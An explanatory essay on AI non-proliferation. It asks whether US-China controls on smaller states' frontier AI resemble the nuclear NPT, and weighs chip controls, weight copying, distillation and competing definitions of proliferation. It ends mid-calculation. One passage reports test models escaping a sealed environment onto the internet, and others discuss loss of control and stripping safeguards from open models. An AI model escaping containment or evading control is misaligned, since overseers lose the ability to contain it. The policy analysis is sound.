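# Is stopping smaller states from building advanced AI a form of non-proliferation, and who is the real proliferation risk?

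## What is the dispute about?

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to countries that do not have them. Some writers on artificial intelligence want governments to limit the spread of the most capable AI models in a similar way. These writers think the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of these models, could together stop every other country from building them. Critics reply that such a policy targets the wrong countries. They argue that if an AI system causes a catastrophe, it will most likely be one built in an American or Chinese laboratory.

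The United States and China are well ahead of other countries in building frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the AI world "bipolar". He counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He also puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the computing power of large groups of AI chips) at about 75 percent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. These figures are more than a year old, and "notable" is a looser category than "frontier", but the two countries lead by a wide margin on both measures.

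The United States and China are therefore the great powers in AI. Every other country is a smaller state in this field, whatever the size of its economy or army. The richer or more influential ones, such as Germany, Canada, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, are often called middle powers, though there is no agreed list. Segal's list includes the European Union as a bloc, the Gulf states and Japan. Forethought, a research group that expects American companies to be the ones to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks), adds Britain and Taiwan.

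### "Someone else will build it"

The idea that the great powers could stop everyone else from building advanced AI grew out of a debate about pausing its development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction, and it wants governments to halt the work until someone knows how to do it safely. The usual objection is that a pause binds only those who agree to it, so less careful developers would carry on and build superintelligence first.

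In American debates, the careless party is nearly always said to be China. *AI race*, an opinion column in the newspaper Mint, rejects the argument that if Silicon Valley does not build these systems, someone else, probably Chinese, will. The argument does have real force against a pause by the United States alone, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes this. The team writes that a halt by only the leading country is most likely insufficient, because the country in second place will catch up and then continue as before.

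If China pauses too, anyone who still objects has to name a third country, and the candidates are much weaker. MIRI's team still takes them seriously, because a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo the caution of every state inside it. Researchers might emigrate to a country that had not signed, and even a handful would matter, because few people know how to advance frontier AI. A government that had signed might secretly move its research to such a country, and governments that feared being overtaken might never sign.

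The team's answer is to control hardware. A coalition that included the United States, China and the few other countries that supply the chip industry could refuse advanced chips to everyone outside it, and without large numbers of those chips an outsider could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. MIRI has written a draft treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In this scheme, the controls on smaller states support the halt at home by assuring the countries that stop that others will not continue without them.

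### With or without restraint at home

The claim that Washington and Beijing could stop the rest of the world from building advanced AI has two versions. In the self-restraint version, they stop building it themselves, or at least accept strict limits, and then hold others to the same rule. In the others-only version, they keep building it but deny chips to everyone else and punish anyone who tries to get around the ban. The controls would work equally well in either version. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from people defending one version while their critics attack the other.

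Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include a scenario similar to each. One is an internationally coordinated halt. The other is a US National Project, in which the American government races ahead and seeks "unilateral control over global AI development". They rate each scenario on four dangers: loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse), misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and "lock-in" (a harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becoming permanent). They rate the halt as low risk on the first three and moderate on lock-in. They rate the National Project as low risk on misuse and high on the other three.

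The rating for misuse is the same in both scenarios. Misuse is the danger that grows most directly with the number of people who hold a powerful model, and keeping that number small seems to help whether or not the builders restrain themselves. By these ratings, the National Project leaves the danger from the builders in place. The ratings are the judgement of two MIRI researchers who favour the halt. Their National Project also has a single leading country. If two great powers both kept building while jointly policing the rest, each would still have the other to race against, and it is not obvious that war or loss of control would become less likely.

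Others prefer to let the leader keep going. The blog The Glittering Eye quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on a similar choice. The United States could take a lead and then, with partners, enforce tolerable norms on the rest of the world, or all nations could agree not to proceed, at least along certain lines. Cowen finds the first option obviously better. It is attractive because the leading country gives up nothing and need not trust a rival to keep a promise. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Such a plan doesn't need China's cooperation, but it gives China a strong reason to race because China is one of the countries it would hold back.

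That last point is the physicist Max Tegmark's main complaint in *The Hopium Wars*, which quotes Amodei's plan at length. Tegmark calls the contest between the two countries a "suicide race", because he expects one of them to build human-level AI before anyone has learned to control it, and then both lose. He would have each government, out of self-interest, adopt safety standards for its own companies and ban AI that nobody can show to be controllable. His plan also extends to smaller states. Once both governments had done this, he writes, they would have an incentive to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit", so that companies could not escape the standards by moving to a country with a weak or corrupt government.

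Tegmark thus believes both that the great powers are the source of the danger and that they should police everyone else. These beliefs are compatible, and he is not alone in holding them. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, warns that Beijing and Washington risk a "reckless sprint" and also asks them to lead in setting rules for the world. In the self-restraint version, the two beliefs depend on each other, since no government would halt its own laboratories unless it thought the danger lay there. Senator Bernie Sanders took the same view of the danger's source in September 2026, when he called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

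The dispute is about a version of non-proliferation that restricts only other states and leaves the world's most advanced projects running. The essay *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes three ways an American superintelligence project could go wrong even if no smaller state ever built anything: China might see it as a threat to its existence and escalate, the developers might lose control of the system, and the power it conferred might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* offers less speculative evidence, recounting how models that OpenAI was testing in 2026 got out of a sealed test environment and onto the open internet without anyone having passed them to a new owner.

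### Making and copying a frontier model

How far the great powers could control other countries depends on what a country needs to get a powerful model, and it can get one in several ways.

A model consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous quantity of text and other data, split into tokens that are each about the size of a short word. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the model can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further, using worked examples and rewarding good answers, to make it more useful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

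Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For the standard design, a rule of thumb gives the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data. It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One good AI chip, sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take some 475 years. Ten thousand of them would take about seventeen days, and the largest training runs are considerably bigger than this. This is why people who want to control AI talk so much about compute, the computing power used to train or run a model.

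Copying a model is much easier than training one. At two bytes per weight, the invented model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk, and a single server with a few high-end chips can run it. Serving millions of users takes many more chips, so a country without them could have the model and still get only limited use from it. The commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), also in AI Frontiers, emphasizes this difference from nuclear technology. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, whereas a trained model is software that its owner can copy indefinitely.

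Most American developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through the cloud. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, and the company can cut the customer off. But customers can also rent the chips themselves through the cloud. A team in a country with no advanced chips can rent a data centre abroad and train its own model there, unless the owner checks what customers are doing. This is partly why MIRI's team wants its coalition to verify how members' chips are used.

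Some companies publish the weights instead. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Chinese developers have leaned towards open release and American ones mostly against it, according to the Associated Press, in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A thief who steals a closed model's weights can do much the same with them as someone who downloads an open model.

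Distillation lets a developer imitate a strong model without having its weights. The developer asks the model a large number of questions and trains a different model on the answers. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, and the developer still needs chips and a decent model to start with, but distillation saves much of the work of finding out how to produce such answers. The Associated Press reports that Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. That description fits distillation, though the article does not use the word.

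Open release, theft and distillation all start from a model someone else has already trained. Chip controls make it much harder for a smaller state to train its own frontier model, but they do little to stop it from acquiring a copy of one. The choice between the two versions therefore affects how AI spreads as well as the danger where it is first developed. If the great powers stop at home, the best model available to copy stays about as capable as it was when they stopped. If they restrain only others, the models that can be copied or leaked keep improving every few months.

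### The treaty behind the comparison

People who compare AI with the bomb usually have in mind the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968. It grew out of what the magazine Asterisk calls a "tacit partnership" between the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in the middle of their own arms race, when many more countries were expected to acquire them. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them, and the other members promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the civil nuclear facilities of states without the bomb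 to check that nuclear material is not put to military use, as Chatham House explains in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). In return, Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, and the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

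Supporters of both versions of the AI proposal can cite this treaty as a precedent. Five states keep nuclear weapons while many more renounce them, which resembles the others-only version. Article VI also points towards restraint by the powerful states, but sets no deadline. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement likens the draft to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements. However, the draft would have the leading states stop their own work towards superintelligence from the start, whereas the NPT did not require the five to give up their weapons before other states renounced theirs.

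AI also divides countries differently than the NPT does. Of the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, only the United States and China are great powers in AI. Russia, Britain and France are smaller states in AI, and a bargain between Washington and Beijing would require them to accept the position there that the NPT gives to countries without nuclear weapons.

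## What counts as proliferation, for nuclear weapons and for AI?

Proliferation has a fairly clear meaning for nuclear weapons because the NPT covers a particular kind of object, but nobody has agreed on a comparable object for AI. The treaty's members make promises about nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and a device either produces a nuclear explosion or does not. Without the phrase about other devices, a country could have built a bomb and called it an excavating tool, since engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear blasts.

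The treaty also defines nuclear-weapon states by what they had done by a set date, regardless of what they can do now. The text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, sets the cut-off for a first nuclear explosion at 1 January 1967. China, the last of the five to qualify, first tested in 1964. India first tested in 1974, after the cut-off. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the treaty and could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons.

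The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from building them or accepting them from others. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer a weapon to "any recipient whatsoever", which covers armed groups as well as governments. Their promise not to help others build weapons is narrower. It covers only help to countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States may still help Britain improve its warheads.

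Inspectors focus mostly on material, because a finished bomb is easy to hide and too late to prevent. Under Article III, exporters may sell uranium, plutonium, or equipment specially designed to process them to countries without the bomb only if the material comes under IAEA inspection. A country can therefore gradually get close to a weapon without breaking its central promise, and other governments may act before it tests one. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, although Iran had never exploded a device.

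### Horizontal and vertical proliferation

Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of a dangerous technology to new owners, from vertical proliferation, growth in the number or power of the weapons that existing owners hold. Usage varies a little. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a short guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), uses "horizontal" for spread to countries without nuclear weapons and "vertical" for better weapons in existing stockpiles. The journal *Russia in Global Affairs* applies "vertical" to any build-up by the leading nuclear states. FAS adds that terrorist groups have become a new concern in this century. Deterrence does not work on them in the usual way because they have no territory against which anyone could threaten to retaliate.

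Vertical proliferation is happening now. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and reports that all nine nuclear-armed states were still modernising their arsenals. The world total, which also includes retired warheads, is still falling, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes these estimates.

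The NPT does very little about vertical proliferation. Its only operative clause on the subject is Article VI, the promise to negotiate towards disarmament, whereas the clauses on horizontal proliferation come with inspectors and export rules. *Outcome Pending Negotiations* (Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete, 2026) describes the treaty's core goal as avoiding a new wave of horizontal proliferation, and describes China, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, as rapidly expanding its arsenal. That expansion may be hard to reconcile with Article VI, but it involves no new nuclear-weapon state and no forbidden transfer.

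A lecture text from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) rests on two different fears, of the bomb spreading and of the superpowers racing, and that anyone interpreting it must choose which comes first. On this view, the usual description of the treaty as resting equally on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use is diplomatically convenient but hides the conflict. In practice, governments have put the fear of spread first, and this has damaged the treaty. The journal article *Crisis in arms control* summarises work by Jana Baldus, Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich, who find that the absence of meaningful disarmament has steadily eroded it.

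For nuclear weapons, non-proliferation has always mainly meant restraining those who do not yet have them. By that standard alone, a joint American and Chinese effort to stop everyone else from building frontier AI would qualify, even if both countries kept rapidly developing their own. But the NPT specifies what must not spread, and that has not yet been settled for AI.

### What could spread

At least five things could be said to proliferate in AI, and they spread in quite different ways.

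Advanced chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material. They are physical objects made in countable numbers, and a frontier project needs thousands of them. A government can license their sale and, with some effort, find out where they went.

When people talk about a country "having" advanced AI, they usually mean that it can train a frontier model. This takes chips, electricity, data, money and experienced staff. Nobody can ship this ability to another country, and it is hard to say exactly when a country has it. The frontier also moves. If a country could train a model as good as today's best three years from now, it might still be no closer to the frontier than it is today.

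A country can skip training a model if it obtains the weights of one that is already trained. Because copying weights costs almost nothing, they spread more like documents than weapons. Governments have tried to control software before. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, which added certain hacking software to its list in 2013.

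Access to a running model is easier to withdraw than the other four, because the company can close the account. Whether it counts as proliferation depends on which threat is the concern. Someone who needs help with a single attack may get all they want from a few weeks of access if the safeguards fail, but a government that wants AI its rivals cannot switch off gains very little from this kind of access.

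Research knowledge is the hardest to contain. According to Scher, the secrets behind better training methods are often small pieces of knowledge, and researchers can test many of them with little computing power. He cites an estimate that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight high-end chips. American law offers a strong precedent for controlling ideas, since it treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. But Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord has used that history to argue that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory with wartime security.

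These five can change independently. Engineers in a country could download a Chinese model even if the United States stopped every shipment of chips there. A country that bought a large number of chips from the United States might never train anything important.

### Who uses the word, and for what

People who call for AI non-proliferation usually choose one of these things and one kind of recipient, often without mentioning the others.

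In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, whom they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to head Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They rely on deterrence rather than non-proliferation to restrain the United States and China. They expect each to hold back from a bid for dominance because the other would sabotage it, much as nuclear powers deter each other. Rogue actors are less predictable, so the plan is to limit what they can do rather than rely on influencing their intentions. Chips, model weights and access to dangerous capabilities matter in this plan mainly because terrorists or a pariah state might get them. Germany or Canada building a frontier model would be a different problem, and might not be a problem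 at all.

MIRI's researchers propose a much broader prohibition. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* forbids every member, including the United States and China, to develop superintelligence. The commentary on the article calls this stronger than Article I of the NPT, because a single superintelligence, built by anyone, would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. This is closer to a universal ban than to the NPT, and one of the precedents the commentary cites is the ban on laser weapons designed to blind people.

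MIRI's work uses the word less consistently. The draft agreement uses "nonproliferation" mainly for measures against countries that stay outside it. Scher, who helped write it, later used the same heading both for keeping models that could automate AI research from spreading and for preventing anyone from developing them at all. Under that usage, a laboratory could cause proliferation just by training such a model, without sharing anything.

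In export-control policy, "proliferation" generally refers to the spread of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. It proposes building on them with a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would restrict access to the most advanced chips for countries that did not join. The 2022 controls were aimed chiefly at China, however, so the nearest thing to AI non-proliferation that governments have tried was one great power restraining the other, rather than both restraining everyone else.

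### The case against the comparison

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University think comparing AI to nuclear technology is a mistake. They argue in a commentary in AI Frontiers that the two differ in three ways that matter for policy: AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, it has no input that suppliers can reliably withhold, and its value increases gradually.

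Horowitz and Kahn's central argument is that AI has no input that a group of suppliers could withhold. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members control enriched uranium and plutonium, sell nuclear materials to countries that want electricity, and refuse those that seem to want bombs. Such a cartel works only if it controls something that nobody else can get without it, which economists call an excludable input. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI has none, the technology would spread whatever agreements the great powers signed.

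#### Chips and fissile material

Computing power is the obvious candidate for an excludable input. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but they argue that smugglers get around chip controls, that Chinese firms may in time learn to make the chips they cannot buy, and that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They add that the controls give the excluded country a strong incentive to find substitutes.

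Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and more compute tends to give a more capable model, much as more fissile material can give a larger explosion. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. This is evidence that chips matter, but it does not show that the number of chips needed for a given score stays the same.

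It has in fact been falling quickly. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². At the estimated rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

in three years, and in a little over four years it would need less than 10²² and escape the approval rule as well. MIRI's researchers draw the conclusion that chip controls are not enough, and would restrict research into better methods too. Nothing comparable happens with plutonium, where clever design can reduce the amount a bomb needs but not by a factor of three every year.

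Chips differ from fissile material in other ways. Instruments can detect the radiation from uranium and plutonium, but a chip in a warehouse looks like any other electronics. A data centre can reuse its chips to train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount with which a country might make a bomb. There is no comparable threshold for chips, because a developer with half as many can run them for twice as long. The greatest difference is that a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied and sent to other countries electronically.

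Nuclear material is harder to withhold than the comparison suggests. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the difficult part is enriching it. Despite the cartel, four countries beyond the five recognised by the NPT have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some before dismantling them. The cartel slowed proliferation and probably prevented some, but it did not make the bomb unobtainable. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can also buy time, but object to the idea that they could lock the technology down completely. MIRI's researchers do not need chip controls alone to work permanently if research can be halted as well. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much time chip controls would buy, and for what purpose.

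Chips are partly excludable because a determined cartel could make it slow and expensive for a smaller state to train a frontier model, though it could not do the same for copying one. Horowitz and Kahn add that if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips. This is a strong objection to a regime meant to limit every serious use of AI, but a weaker one to a regime that tries only to stop new countries from training the best models.

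#### Civilian uses

Horowitz and Kahn correctly note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI could be useful in nearly every industry. But nuclear technology also has civilian uses, including in medicine, and the NPT's drafters took care to allow them. A non-proliferation treaty can therefore cover a technology that has both good and bad uses.

This was possible because inspectors could tell the uses apart. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to around 5 percent, while bomb-makers generally want around 90 percent, and someone with the right instruments can measure the difference. With AI, the same chips in the same building can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a frontier model the next, so an inspector has to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are.

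MIRI's draft agreement tries to draw a comparable line by limiting the size of training runs and allowing groups of more than sixteen high-end chips, or their equivalent, only in facilities that inspectors monitor. Sixteen such chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the chip rule would affect much ordinary business and university research. The size of a training run, measured in operations, is also only a rough guide to a model's danger. The draft's own examples of models above its limit include DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that people already use for everyday work. Drawing the line is therefore possible, but it would heavily burden legitimate users. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, but giving up the training of large models also means losing some of AI's civilian value.

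#### Value by degrees

A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position in the world even if the weapon is old-fashioned. Horowitz and Kahn call this effect binary. They argue that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose effect depends on how good a country's technology is and how well the country uses it. If so, nobody can say at what point a country has "gone nuclear" in AI, and there is no obvious event for a treaty to prevent.

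They make an exception for superintelligence, which might give whoever built it a lasting advantage over everyone else, so having it or not would matter a great deal. But they set it aside as "an ambiguous and unproven concept", while Hendrycks and colleagues and MIRI's researchers both consider it the main reason to worry. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether superintelligence is likely, which a comparison with nuclear weapons cannot settle.

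Even if such a threshold exists, it would be harder to use in a treaty than the nuclear one, because governments would have to act before anyone had crossed it. The NPT's negotiators knew what a nuclear explosion was, but nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. MIRI's researchers admit this, and they set their limit low for that reason. A limit that low forbids a lot of harmless work, but a higher one might take effect too late.

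If AI improves by degrees, vertical proliferation also matters more than it does with nuclear weapons, where one more American warhead hardly changes what a new nuclear state could do. A new American model may do something no earlier model could, and others may soon learn the methods behind it through publication, imitation or theft.

### Whether the comparison has to be close

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) partly defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works covered the first years after the discovery of fission, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that scholars use the comparison for several purposes that don't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely.

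Nuclear history gives writers on AI terms such as deterrence and stability for describing how rivals behave. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. The failure of that effort offers a lesson that doesn't depend on chips resembling uranium. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One of the works in the review attributes the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance, and warns that a scheme locking in one country's lead in AI would probably be received the same way.

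Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. These criteria make sense for a study of lessons, but they probably excluded some people who think there are no lessons to draw. Her review shows how scholars can use the comparison well, but it can't tell us how often the comparison misleads people.

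Hatz's finding also doesn't refute the cartel argument. She distinguishes these looser uses of the analogy from copying a nuclear policy directly, which requires the two technologies to be alike in the relevant respect. A plan for two great powers to deny chips to everyone else copies nuclear export control directly, so it depends on chips working enough like uranium, even if the analogy is useful for other purposes. One of the less literal proposals she reviewed, an "NPT+", would permit some proliferation. It would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of countries, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for the rest.

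Rebecca Gibbons (2026) is more critical of the analogy in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks at the end of September. By then, talk of AI as the new bomb was common in Washington. A congressional advisory commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who commands the technology, what safety means for it, and how the Manhattan Project label affects policy.

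Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful when it comes to who has the authority to act. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can also decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage when its owner uses it, a released model may do its damage later, when strangers misuse it. Gibbons quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose and improvable capability.

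It is very hard to define AI proliferation by which countries receive the technology. The NPT's members are governments, and in 1968 governments owned all the nuclear weapons. But a single company can now give an AI model to every country at once, including countries that never asked for it. If that is proliferation, the company that published the model is the proliferator, and its home government is best placed to prevent it.

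### Five events under five definitions

The table shows how five meanings of proliferation differ by applying each to five events. The first column of answers follows the NPT, treating a frontier model as if it were a bomb. The second uses vertical proliferation, and the other three follow Hendrycks and colleagues, MIRI's researchers and export-control policy.

| Event | Another state gets a frontier model | An existing owner's AI gets stronger | A rogue actor gets dangerous AI | Anyone moves towards superintelligence | Advanced chips spread |
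|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory trains a stronger model | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company publishes a frontier model's weights | Yes | No | Yes | If the model can do AI research | No |
| The UAE buys advanced chips | Not yet | No | No | If nobody monitors the chips | Yes |
| France trains its own frontier model | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| A gang steals a frontier model's weights | No | No | Yes | If the model can do AI research | No |

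The American training run is the clearest case of vertical proliferation. MIRI's researchers would object to it if it was large enough, whoever ran it. Under the other three definitions, the run is not proliferation, because the model and the chips have not moved. Only a later leak of the weights would count, even if the model had been dangerous from the day it was finished.

Publishing the Chinese weights gives other states a frontier model. The NPT prohibits receiving a weapon as well as building one, so by analogy every government that downloaded the model would count as having acquired it. Terrorists could download it too, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues single out open-weight models as a risk. Export controls on chips don't cover the release of weights. MIRI's researchers would care mainly about whether the model could speed up work towards superintelligence.

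The sale to the UAE is almost the reverse. It is exactly what chip policy is meant to control, even if an American official approves the licence. In NPT terms, it looks more like buying reactor fuel, which a country may do if inspectors can track the material. MIRI's draft would allow similar purchases by members that accepted monitoring, and would deny the chips to countries that didn't join. Hendrycks and colleagues would worry about where the chips went next, since the buyer is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state.

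France is the test case for the proposal that the two great powers should police everyone else. A new state has built a frontier model, which is clearly horizontal proliferation by analogy with the NPT, even though France is one of the five countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons. MIRI's researchers would also count it as proliferation, for the same reason they count the American model. Hendrycks and colleagues would not, because France is not a rogue actor. Export-control policy would not cover it either if the French company used chips it already owned.

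The theft is horizontal proliferation in the broad sense because the gang is a new owner, though not a state. The NPT would forbid anyone to give the gang a weapon, but it covers theft less fully. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such theft as the central case, and it can occur without any state building anything.

No event counts as proliferation in every column, so whether stopping smaller states is non-proliferation depends partly on the meaning chosen. In the NPT's sense, it clearly is. Hendrycks and colleagues count it only when the state is a pariah, and MIRI's researchers treat it as one part of a rule that must also bind the United States and China. Defining proliferation as spread to new countries rules out the American laboratory as a proliferation risk, however dangerous its model is. The definition doesn't establish whether that model, the French one or the gang's stolen copy is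 most likely to cause a catastrophe.

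## How close are smaller states to building frontier models?

No smaller state, including France, has trained a frontier model. The closest so far is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral launched as a preview in October 2026. In independent tests, it scored a little below the best open-weight models from China and far below the best American models. Closing that gap would take far more chips than Mistral used, and many of the chips in smaller states are owned or used by someone else.

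### Chips by location, owner and user

Segal's 2025 shares, about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, match those that Pilz and colleagues reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They put China's share at around 40 percent at the start of 2022, but suspected that gaps in their data might explain that peak.

*Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate based on customs records and figures on domestic chip production. It reports that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, compared with 10 percent in the earlier study, but the methods differ, so the rise may not be real. Some of the 18 percent may also have moved on to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers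 had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit for adding up different kinds of chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's split would place about three million of those outside the two great powers.

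Both sets of shares count chips by location. Counting by owner gives smaller states a lower share, because American companies often build data centres abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five companies' 71 percent is about as large a share as Epoch finds in the whole United States. Chips may also be used by companies that don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies.

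In the Gulf, the answer depends on how computing power is counted. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, which G42, the UAE's national AI company, was to build with American partners. The first part is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* lists the cluster's country as the UAE, its owner as Stargate (OpenAI's data-centre venture) and its user as OpenAI. Counting these chips by location would make the UAE one of the best-equipped countries in the world, but counting them by owner or user would add them to the American total.

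Malaysia is a similar case, with Chinese users. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI has identified outside the two great powers is in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. Epoch's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that it held 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, twice as many as in April, and lists the chips' owner as unknown. DayOne, which runs the site, began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, and ByteDance and Alibaba have driven much of the region's building boom, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), from the Brazilian news site iG, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China gets about 24 percent of its computing power through remote access to data centres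 abroad, three quarters of them in South-East Asia. The US government moved to stop such rentals in November 2026.

A host government could seize a data centre on its territory, but it would then have to run it without the foreign suppliers of its spare parts and software, and without the customers who pay for it. The count by location therefore overstates what smaller states could train for themselves.

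### What a frontier training run takes

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and the developer is willing to wait 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is then

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

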